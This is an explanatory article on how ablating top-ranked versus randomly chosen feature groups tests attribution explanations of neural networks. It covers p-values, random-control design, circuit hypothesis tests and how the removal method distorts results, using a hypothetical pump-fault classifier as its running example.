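# What ablating important and random feature groups shows about an explanation of a neural network, and what it leaves open about causes

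## What does a feature-group explanation claim?

A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as a label or a probability. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The resulting network can be very accurate even when its developers cannot tell why a particular input produced a particular output. The field of explainable AI tries to find those reasons, and one of the most common explanations it offers is a ranking of the features that mattered most to a decision.

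A *feature* is a single quantity that the network works with, such as a pixel, a word, or a temperature reading. A *feature group* is a set of features that an explanation scores as one unit. An *attribution score* is the number the explanation gives a feature or group for its part in one decision.

Suppose an engineer monitors water pumps with a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs into categories. For each pump, it reads 12 groups of measurements, including vibration, oil temperature, motor current and flow rate, with several sensor readings in each group. The classifier reports that one pump has a worn bearing, with a probability of 0.90. The attached explanation gives vibration a score of 0.5 and oil temperature a score of 0.3, and the other ten groups share the remaining 0.2. This example is invented, but DEFault++, a fault-diagnosis tool that Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026)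 present in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, sorts its measurements into 12 groups for one family of models and reports scores of this kind.

There are many ways to compute such scores. A popular one uses the Shapley value from game theory, which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe as an average contribution. To score vibration, the method adds it to every possible selection of the other eleven groups (2,048 in all), records how much the output changes each time, and takes a weighted average of the changes.

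An engineer who doubts the ranking can test it by *ablation*, removing a group and running the rest of the model again. The classifier still needs input for all twelve groups, so the engineer usually replaces the missing readings with zeros, averages, or readings from another pump. This choice is the *removal method*. If removing vibration and oil temperature lowers the probability of a worn bearing from 0.90 to 0.35, the *drop* is 0.55. Removing any two groups might lower the probability, so the engineer also removes randomly chosen pairs in the same way, as a *random control*. A group is *necessary* if the decision changes without it, and *sufficient* if the decision stays the same with that group alone. If vibration and motor current provide the same evidence of a worn bearing, either may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

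Features can also come from a network's *activations*, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Researchers try to break these into meaningful parts with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the usual design. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as b + Dz, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λΩ(z), that keeps the list sparse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters. However,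 one concept may split across several features, or a specialized feature may absorb a broader property, so an inactive feature does not prove that the network lacks the information.

### Why explanations score groups

Three vibration sensors on the same pump housing give nearly identical readings, so removing one changes little while the other two still carry the signal. Each sensor looks unimportant when tested alone, but the diagnosis fails when all three are removed. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) documents this effect in models that add up a separate curve for each feature. It shows that correlation can lower every individual score and hide the set's total signal, using two real datasets, from neuroscience and healthcare, and three synthetic ones. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) adds that the same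 evidence can be counted twice, so it scores sets of features directly. The sets can come from domain knowledge, from clustering correlated features, or from the structure of the model.

Features that act only in combination are a harder case, for which *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) gives a proof. The paper studies self-attributing networks, whose output is by construction a sum of contributions α₁ + α₂ + … from single features or from groups. If the contributions are right, inserting some features into an empty input should change the true answer by exactly the total of their contributions. The *insertion error* is the mismatch between that change and that total, added up over every possible set of features.

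Per-feature contributions can fail even with only two on/off features. Suppose the true answer is the product of the two, so it equals 1 only when both are on. Inserting either feature alone changes nothing, so the contributions α₁ and α₂ should both be 0. Inserting both changes the answer by 1, so α₁ + α₂ should be 1. No two numbers meet all these conditions, and the total error, |α₁| + |α₂| + |1 − α₁ − α₂|, is always at least 1. If the pair is treated as one group with a contribution of 1, the error is zero.

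You and colleagues proved a lower bound of this kind for a sum of two overlapping products, and the bound rose exponentially with the number of features when they computed it. They also proved that a polynomial with m terms never needs more than m groups to reach zero error. The theorem covers models that add contributions together. Its polynomials contain interacting features, whose effects depend on each other, although the paper speaks of correlated features. Neither property implies the other. For example, two sensors can give nearly identical readings without interacting. Good groups may also be hard to find, even when a proof shows that they exist. On the image benchmark ImageNet-S, the paper's own model, which learns its groups during training, had an error rate of 26.7%, the lowest among the self-attributing models compared, while the ordinary network it was built on had an error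 rate of 9.7%.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) later found a different limit, one that does come from correlation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, they proved that when features rise and fall together, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If two features are interchangeable, training can produce equally good models that rely more on either one, so a faithful ranking has to reverse from one model to the other. Their example is a credit model in which, over 20 retrainings, income can come out as the top factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They propose averaging scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties among interchangeable features, which comes close to treating those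 features as one unit. A ranking can still be true of the one model it describes, since one copy of the credit model may really use income while another uses the debt-to-income ratio.

*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to attribution scores derived from game theory, points out that a score for a whole group of features gives the group's contribution but not the credit due to each member. An alternative, the Owen value, first divides credit among the groups and then splits each group's share among its members. The pump explanation scores only whole groups, so it leaves open whether all the vibration sensors mattered or only one did. Dividing the same readings into different groups could also have produced a different top two.

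### Three readings of one sentence

"The classifier reported a worn bearing because of vibration and oil temperature." An engineer can take this sentence in at least three ways.

The most modest interpretation is that the classifier would have been less likely to report a worn bearing if the vibration and temperature readings had been different or missing. Ablation directly tests this claim about how one decision depends on its inputs.

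A stronger reading is a claim about *mechanism*, the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. On this reading, the classifier reached its answer by combining the two groups in a particular way. It might add up evidence from both, or it might make the diagnosis from vibration alone and use oil temperature only to decide how much vibration counts as normal. Ablating both groups could produce the same drop of 0.55 in either case. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps between dependence and mechanism. Showing that a component affects the behavior establishes its causal relevance. The first step from there is to identify what operation the component performs (its causal role), and the second is to identify how the roles depend on one another. Each step requires experiments whose predicted results differ between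 the rival accounts. In the pump case, one might vary oil temperature while holding vibration fixed, and check whether the classifier's vibration threshold shifts.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a related distinction between reproducing a model's outputs and matching its internal steps one by one. An explanation can do the first without doing the second.

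On the boldest reading, *causal attribution*, the explanation means that vibration and heat cause the bearing to wear out. The causation very likely runs the other way, with poor lubrication or a misaligned shaft, say, wearing out the bearing, which then shakes and runs hot. These symptoms are still good evidence for the classifier to use. But a mechanic who read the explanation causally, and bolted the pump down harder to stop the vibration, would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct description of the classifier. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that accuracy tests compare predictions with outcomes and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, but neither compares how the model works with how the thing it predicts works.

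Removing a feature group is an intervention, because the experimenter changes something and watches the result. "Correlation is not causation" is therefore the wrong objection to ablation. Janzing and colleagues make this point with the do-operator from causal statistics, where do(X = x) means setting a variable to x rather than observing that it equals x. Take a model that outputs its first input and ignores its second, and data in which the two inputs are always equal, each being 0 or 1 half the time. The second input predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output. For an input where both equal 1, Shapley values based on observation give the ignored input a score of 1/4, while those based on intervention correctly give it 0.

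Ablation therefore gives causal evidence about how a model's output depends on its input. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true properties from the numbers fed into the algorithm, and they treat only the numbers as causes of the algorithm's output. When the engineer blanks out the vibration readings, the change in the classifier's input changes its diagnosis, but the pump keeps turning as before. Dependence and causal attribution are both causal claims, but the first is about what makes a classifier report wear and the second is about what wears out a bearing. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) finds conditions under which the effect of changing a model's input matches a direct cause in the world, but warns that this match does not hold in general.

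### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation that lists vibration and oil temperature will convince most mechanics, because worn bearings do shake and heat up. It would be just as convincing if the classifier had actually used the pump's age instead. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language-processing systems, gave the field its standard terms for this distinction. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

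Jacovi and Goldberg used this distinction to argue that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, since anyone who could do so would already understand the model. They also advised against scoring explanations by human annotations of which features ought to matter, because a faithful explanation of a model's mistake may well look odd. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because they could use sensible-looking highlights to decide when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

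Ablation avoids these traps because it relies only on the model's response, but it makes an assumption of its own. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such "erasure" tests to the idea that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, an idea they report without endorsing. Scoring by group relaxes the independence assumption within groups but not between them. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since every explanation simplifies and so must fail somewhere. A more useful measure would show how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks or inputs.

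The definition has lasted, but researchers still don't agree on how to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes many working definitions in the literature. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and results can vary across tasks and models. The term is also somewhat imprecise. "True reasoning process" suggests a mechanism, but a test that removes feature groups and records the drop can show only that the model depends on them.

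Two recent papers use the phrase *internal faithfulness* for nearly opposite things. Jahan and colleagues use it to mean that the reported groups affect the tool's own decision. Their ablation test supports this, but they deny that it establishes the true causal explanation of the fault. "Internal" there means internal to the model, as against the world outside it. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, a study of image classifiers, would call that same property *external* faithfulness, because it concerns how the output changes when features are removed. They reserve "internal" for explanations that keep the network on its usual computational pathway, which they approximate by measuring how well each layer's activations are preserved when only the highlighted parts of the image remain. An explanation can do well on one property and poorly on the other. When they optimized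 explanations for the output alone, those explanations scored highest on the test that adds important pixels back, but the activations deviated from normal about six times as much as in versions that also protected the pathway.

From here on, internal faithfulness means, as it does for Jahan and colleagues, that the model's decision depends on the feature groups an explanation names. An internally faithful explanation can still be wrong about the model's mechanism or about the bearing.

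## How does removing important groups and random groups test an explanation?

An engineer who doubts the pump explanation can test it in five steps.

1. Choose a number that measures how strongly the model favors its decision, such as the probability of a worn bearing, and record it for the untouched input.
2. Rank the groups by attribution score.
3. Remove the top *k* groups together, run the model again, and record the drop.
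4. Remove *k* randomly chosen groups in the same way and record that drop. Repeat with many random sets.
5. Compare the top groups' drop with the random ones.

If f(x) is the model's score for an input x, and x∖S is the same input without the groups in S, the drop in score is D(S) = f(x) − f(x∖S). The test removes the top groups together because, when two groups carry the same evidence, removing either one alone may barely change the score.

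The score need not be a probability. Jahan and colleagues remove the top two of DEFault++'s 12 or 13 groups and compare the effect on a distance-based score with the effect of removing two random groups. They give each possible root cause of a fault a *prototype*, the average internal representation of its training examples, and the tool chooses the cause with the nearest prototype. The *prototype-distance gap* is the distance to the nearest rival prototype minus the distance to the chosen one, so a gap near zero means the two are almost equally near. Because squared distances add up across groups, the gap is a sum with one term per group. DEFault++ computes its attribution scores from the same terms by setting the negative ones to zero and rescaling the rest to total 1.

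This close link between score and explanation could make the test too easy. If removing a group only deleted its term from the sum, the gap would shrink by exactly that term, so removing the top two groups would always shrink it more than removing any other pair. The outcome is uncertain only if the removal happens before the distances are measured. DEFault++ passes information between related groups three times before it measures distances, so blanking one group's measurements at the input can also change other groups' terms.

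The random control tests whether removing the important groups lowers the probability more than removing random ones does. Removing any two groups might lower it by about 0.55, because the classifier wasn't trained on inputs with missing readings. If random pairs lower it by 0.50 on average, the 0.55 drop from removing the important pair is little evidence for the explanation. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, report a case in which removing the highlighted steps of a language model's reasoning earned a raw score of 0.95 out of 1, although those steps did better than random ones only 19% of the time.

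### How unusual is the drop?

Suppose the engineer tries M random sets, and b of them cause a drop at least as large as the top set's. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (M + 1).

The formula (b + 1)/(M + 1) adds 1 to both counts to include the top set itself. If the ranking were no better than a random draw, the top set would be equally likely to take any place among the M + 1 sets, so this is its chance of landing in the best b + 1 places. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that genetics papers often used b/M instead, which can equal zero. With 1,000 random draws for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no later correction could remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the (b + 1)/(M + 1) formula and gives the conditions under which it holds. For ablation,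 the practical advice is to draw random sets without repeats and to leave the top set out of the draw.

The p-value measures how rarely a random set does as well, but not by how much the top set wins. An effect size fills that gap:

d = (D(top) − average random drop) / standard deviation of the random drops.

When there are few groups, the engineer can try every set instead of drawing sets at random. For example, a hypothetical classifier that reads only 8 groups has 28 pairs to try. The explanation again names vibration and oil temperature.

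| Pair removed | Number of pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration and motor current | 1 | 0.57 |
| **Vibration and oil temperature (top-ranked)** | 1 | 0.55 |
| Motor current and oil temperature | 1 | 0.42 |
| Vibration and one of the five other groups | 5 | 0.37 |
| Motor current and one of the five other groups | 5 | 0.24 |
| Oil temperature and one of the five other groups | 5 | 0.22 |
| Two of the five other groups | 10 | 0.04 |

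The top-ranked pair has the second-largest drop of the 28 pairs, so p = 2/28, or about 0.07, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. But its drop is more than twice the other 27 pairs' average of 0.21, and 2.3 standard deviations above that average. The p-value is high mainly because there are so few pairs. The largest drop would give 1/28, or 0.036. With 12 groups there are 66 pairs, and the second-largest drop would give 0.03. An engineer can therefore get a p-value below the cutoff by splitting the same readings into more groups, which is a good reason to report the effect size and the rank together.

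Researchers have also tried every pair in much larger systems. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines six small language models, each with 144 *attention heads*, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. The heads in each model form 10,296 pairs. In five of the models, exactly one pair was enough on its own to pass the study's 90% accuracy threshold, so that pair's p-value would be 1/10,296. Trying every set of three would take 487,344 runs per input, so most studies of larger sets test only a sample.

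### Choosing the random sets

"Random" can be defined in several ways, and the choice can change the result greatly. In the pump example, 12 of the other 27 pairs contain vibration or oil temperature. If the engineer excludes them, the average random drop falls from 0.21 to 0.11 and the effect size rises from 2.3 to almost 5, even though the classifier and measurements are the same. The p-value barely changes, to 1/16, because only 15 pairs remain. Excluding the top groups is reasonable for testing whether the named groups matter more than the unnamed ones. It cannot show that the explanation found the best pair, because it leaves out the pair of vibration and motor current, which did slightly better.

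Some studies use the bottom-ranked groups as the control, but a ranking could pass this test even if the groups between the top and bottom were in random order. In the example, removing the bottom-ranked groups would cause a drop of 0.04, which makes the top pair look excellent by comparison.

Almost every study uses random sets of the same size as the important set. *MechRL* (2026) calls this a check on *specificity*, meaning that which parts are chosen matters, not just how many. But matching size alone can make the test easy to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 sets of connections inside language models with 100 random sets, and each of the 75 outperforms all 100. That is good evidence against luck, but it doesn't help choose among the 75. When an explanation scores groups, size can also be ambiguous, because it can mean the number of groups or the number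 of features in them. Two random groups may hold four sensor readings while the top two hold twelve, so an engineer may need to match the number of readings as well.

The random features should also be about as active as the important ones. This matters particularly for sparse autoencoder features, because most are inactive on any given input and deleting an inactive feature changes nothing. Comparing against inactive features would therefore be too easy a test. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs each feature that responds to a single word or word fragment with five random features of similar strength, measured at the same positions in the text. Removing the single-token features still did more damage, even among the weakest quarter, though the effect was smaller there. The rank correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 for the weakest quarter and 0.69 to 0.83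 for the strongest. A value of 1 would mean that removing the single-token feature did more damage in every comparison.

Close matching excludes features that have no close match. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) matches features by how often they are active. Before matching, the two sets differed by 0.72 standard deviations on this measure. Allowing a gap of at most 5 percentile points cut the difference to 0.03 but kept only 55% of the possible pairs. Allowing 20 points kept 86% and left a difference of 0.17. A strict match is more convincing, but it covers fewer features, and perhaps less typical ones.

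Position inside the network is another possible confounder, since damage to some layers may hurt the output more, regardless of which components the explanation names. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose eight attention heads using strings of repeated symbols, then tested them on a different task, in which a language model read 16 short reports and judged which of two claims had more support. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

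The same study shows that it is much harder to beat a simple ranking than a random one. On the symbol task, the heads chosen by Li and colleagues' search accounted for 66% to 92% of the effect under study, depending on the order of the symbols, while random sets accounted for 2% to 7%. But ranking heads only by their sensitivity scores worked slightly better than the search in all four orderings, which a comparison with random sets alone would not have revealed. The search had an advantage only in a different test, which copied in the heads' average outputs from the opposite condition to see whether the effect came back. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares features chosen by three ranking methods, ablating them alongside an equal number of random features.

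The comparison can also mislead if someone finds the important groups by searching for large drops. If the engineer had tried all 28 pairs and named the one with the largest drop, its p-value on that same pump would automatically be 1/28. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measures this problem in a related setting, where an analyst picks the best of several predictive models and then tests it against shuffled data. With eight candidates and no real signal, the test gave a false positive 24% of the time if the analyst shuffled only after choosing, but 4% if the analyst repeated the whole choice for every shuffle. Another remedy is to test the chosen groups on fresh data. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) selects sets of attention heads on one batch of prompts, then compares them on a new batch with random sets of the same size from the same layers.

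### Many inputs and many explanations

One pump is not enough to show whether this classifier's explanations are reliable in general, so the engineer can repeat the test on many pumps and report the *win rate*, the share of pumps for which removing the top pair causes a larger drop than removing a random pair. Chance alone would give a win rate of 50%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the results of removal tests as estimates of an average over a stated population of inputs and removals. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, then n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent tests are enough to put the estimate within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ. A margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 738 tests. This guarantee holds only if the experimenter fixes the number of tests in advance. An experimenter who checks the results after every test,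 and stops when they look good, needs a wider margin. The paper's simplest method that allows constant checking gives a margin of about 11 points after 738 tests. In its experiments, a more refined method reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Seven daily readings from one pump provide less evidence than one reading from each of seven pumps. Pooling many tests also makes p-values very small even for modest effects. For example, the study of single-token features pooled thousands of pairs and reported p-values below 10⁻⁹⁴, which reflect the number of pairs as much as the size of the advantage. A high overall win rate can also hide a type of fault for which the explanations usually fail.

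The engineer might instead want to know which individual explanations passed. Testing 1,000 useless explanations at the 0.05 level would produce up to 50 false passes on average. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) treated the search for important features as this kind of multiple testing problem. They replaced features with uninformative values and tried to limit the share of reported features that were false discoveries. One of their two methods provably limits this share but was too slow for large applications, so they used the other, which is approximate, on real datasets.

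Correcting for multiple tests makes it hard for explanations with few groups to pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so testing two explanations lowers it from 0.05 to 0.025. With 8 groups there are 28 possible pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/28, or about 0.036, and neither explanation could pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of passes that are false instead of trying to prevent every false pass. But at the 5% level, at least 715 of 1,000 explanations would still have to name the best pair for any to pass. With 8 groups, the test can therefore show that explanations are usually better than chance, but it can rarely show that a particular one is.

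### Removing groups or keeping only those groups

So far the engineer has removed the named groups, which tests whether they are necessary. The reverse experiment tests whether they are sufficient, by removing everything else. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets, made this pair of tests standard. Its explanations are *rationales*, the words that supposedly led to a prediction. If m(x) is the probability of the predicted label and r is the rationale, then

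comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it weakens the prediction, and a low sufficiency score, because the rationale alone preserves it. For methods that score every word, the benchmark averages results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so the final score does not depend on a single cutoff.

The benchmark also reported results for random word scores, but only as a point of reference, without a significance test. On movie reviews, the ranking method LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. But on medical trial reports, ranking words by the model's attention gave a comprehensiveness of −0.002, practically the same as the −0.001 for random scores.

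The two tests can disagree when groups carry the same evidence. A sufficiency test is also much more drastic, because keeping 2 of 12 groups means removing the other 10, so the result depends heavily on what replaces them.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the result depended on the choice of replacement values. With one choice, keeping only the chosen heads did no better than keeping a random set of the same size or no heads at all. A different choice revealed a difference, and the final set of 189 heads scored +0.89 and +1.26 on two kinds of label, against −0.64 and −0.98 for a random set. The chosen heads also did better than the intact model, which shows that they can do the task but weakens a claim that they reproduce what the whole model does.

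Random controls help establish what a nearly useless network would score. *Query Circuits* (2025) tests whether the chosen connections are necessary by measuring how well the rest of a language model works without them. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the remainder scored about 0.1 to 0.2. Random sets of connections scored about the same, so the remainder's score need not mean that the chosen set missed something.

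### Shi and colleagues' formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these comparisons into formal statistical tests. They studied *circuits*, small subnetworks thought to carry out one task within a language model. Each circuit is a set of connections between components such as attention heads. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the signals on all other connections with zeros or with values from an altered prompt. They measured faithfulness as the average difference between the circuit's score on the task and the full model's score, so lower values mean a more faithful circuit.

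Their closest counterpart to the engineer's test is *partial necessity*, which compares the damage from removing a candidate circuit with the damage from removing random circuits. The null hypothesis is that removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit with probability at most q*, a quantile that the researcher chooses. Shi and colleagues set q* to 0.9, drew 100 random circuits, and used a binomial test at the 0.05 level. To pass under these settings, the candidate's removal has to do more damage than the removal of at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. The simple p-value formula gives the same cutoff, since the p-value is 5/101, just under 0.05, when four random removals do at least as much damage as the candidate's. But the binomial test supports the more specific conclusion that removing the candidate would do more damage than removing at least 90% of all the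 random circuits the researchers could have drawn.

The tests covered four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained models. The *induction* circuit continues a repeated pattern, for example by completing "Petunia Durs" with "ley" after "Vernon Dursley" has appeared. The *indirect object* circuit predicts that John gave the apple to Mary. The *greater-than* circuit predicts that a war that began in 1973 ended in a later year, and the *docstring* circuit predicts the next variable name in code documentation. The tests also covered two circuits that a compiler had hard-coded into their models, so the correct circuits were known in advance.

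All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came only from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit being tested. The choice of where random circuits come from also changed the effect size in the pump example.

A matching sufficiency test checks whether the candidate alone is more faithful than random circuits alone. Shi and colleagues made this test harder by using larger random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. A large enough random circuit will often contain the whole candidate and should then be about as faithful, so we shouldn't expect any candidate to pass at every size.

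Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal instead of with random rivals:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter. The test adds a random, presumably useless path to the circuit, and checks whether removing a real connection changes the score more than removing one of the added connections.

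| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity (rivals from the rest of the model) | Partial necessity (rivals from the whole model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
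| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Fail |

None of the discovered circuits came close to equivalence. The best, the indirect object circuit, beat the full model on 24% of inputs, and the induction circuit did so on only 3%. The greater-than circuit could lose about half its connections, and the indirect object circuit about a fifth, without becoming less faithful. The paper contradicts itself about the docstring circuit, listing it as minimal in the main results but reporting in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections had a significant effect.

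Beating random sets can be weak evidence for an explanation. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed every comparison with random circuits but failed all three stricter tests. Removing either circuit did unusual damage, yet the rest of the network still carried information about the task, and some parts of the circuit were unnecessary.

A circuit passes each of the stricter tests unless the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that it meets the ideal, so passing is easier in a small or noisy experiment. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real failure. Their independence test also computes its p-value without the added 1 that Phipson and Smyth recommend. It reports a p-value of 0.000 for the greater-than circuit, though the correction probably wouldn't change whether that circuit passes.

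They also found that, for the indirect object and greater-than circuits, removing the *entire model* did less damage than removing the candidate circuit. This happened when they used values from altered prompts as replacements, but not when they used zeros. They concluded that the damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit's quality.

Later researchers have adopted the comparison, sometimes with less data. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the sufficiency test to circuits their algorithm had found for three of the same tasks. The circuits were often tiny, with only 0.4% of the model's components in the indirect object case. They report that these circuits beat at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model (80% of the model for the docstring task). The phrase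 "80% more faithful" in their abstract refers to this win rate, not to a difference in faithfulness.

Hsu and colleagues repeated the random sampling only 10 times. If that means 10 random circuits of each size, it is too few for the formal version of the claim. A circuit with a true win rate of exactly 80% would beat all 10 about 11% of the time, so even 10 wins out of 10 would not show a win rate above 80% at the 0.05 level. That would take 14 straight wins, and showing a win rate above 90% would take 29.

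## Does the way a group is removed change the result?

Removing a feature group can lower a network's score by taking away information, which is how the drops have been interpreted so far, or by making the input *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the examples in the training data. If the engineer replaces a pump's vibration readings with zeros, the data describe a running pump that doesn't vibrate. No real pump behaves like that, so the classifier wasn't trained on such inputs and its answer may be close to arbitrary.

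Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

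The errors can also favor a particular answer. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, seem to rely on the pattern of blanked-out regions instead of the visible parts of the image. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which hiding unimportant regions pushes a classifier toward "healthy" even though the tumor is still visible. An ablation test would wrongly count those regions as evidence of a tumor.

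### What each removal method assumes

| Removal method | What the network receives | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter input | The network can handle the shorter input normally |
| Zero | Zeros in place of the group | Zero means "no information" to the network |
| Average | Typical values from the training data | Typical values are neutral and fit the rest of the input |
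| Value from another input | Real values from a different example | The borrowed values don't favor any answer |
| Retraining | A fixed filler, which a new network has learned to expect | The new network relies on the same groups as the old one |

Deletion suits text, where inputs vary in length, but the pump classifier needs a value for every reading, so removed readings must be replaced. Zeros can be ambiguous replacements. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if a filler value also occurs in real data, the model cannot distinguish a genuine value from a missing one. A flow rate of zero, for example, could mean a missing reading or a blocked pipe. Readings from another pump look realistic, but they also affect the diagnosis. If that pump also has a worn bearing, its vibration readings will support the same diagnosis, and the drop will be too small.

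No filler is likely to avoid all of these problems. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared fillers for images and found that the ones that erased more information also pushed the image off-distribution faster.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five ways of removing words from the input of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Each method removed the same random words, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy fell least when the model's attention to the words was blocked or when they were replaced with the mask token used in BERT and RoBERTa's initial training. On short movie-review sentences, replacing the words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. Averaging predictions over plausible substitute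 words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it should have produced the most natural text. This may be because a plausible substitute in a movie review can itself express an opinion.

The same choice arises inside a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an internal component. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), researchers ablated attention heads one at a time in GPT-2 Small, a language model, to find backup heads that take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the resulting ranking of heads scored 0.60 when the ablated head's output was replaced with zeros, 0.69 with values from other inputs and 0.75 with averages.

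The removal method can also change which circuit researchers find. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the indirect object circuit looked less faithful when the test replaced values outside the circuit with values from altered prompts instead of averages. The difference was statistically significant when the test removed whole components, but not individual connections. According to the paper, the circuit's discoverers might have found different connections with a different method, and so explained differently how the model does the task.

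### When does a random control cancel the damage?

A random control is supposed to deal with this problem, since removing random groups also produces a strange input. Suppose that a drop is the sum of two parts, D(S) = I(S) + A(S), where I(S) is the effect of the lost information and A(S) is the effect of the input's strangeness. Real networks may not separate the two so neatly, but the formula shows what the control can do:

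D(top) − D(random) = [I(top) − I(random)] + [A(top) − A(random)].

The second bracket is zero only if removing the top groups makes the input exactly as strange as removing random ones, which is probably not the case in the pump example. A pump with a worn bearing has unusually high vibration and oil temperature, while its flow rate and most other readings are close to average. Replacing the flow rate with its average therefore changes the input very little. Replacing vibration and oil temperature with their averages gives the readings of a smooth, cool pump whose motor draws extra current, a combination that may not appear in the classifier's training data. Removing the top pair would then cause a larger drop partly because it creates a stranger input.

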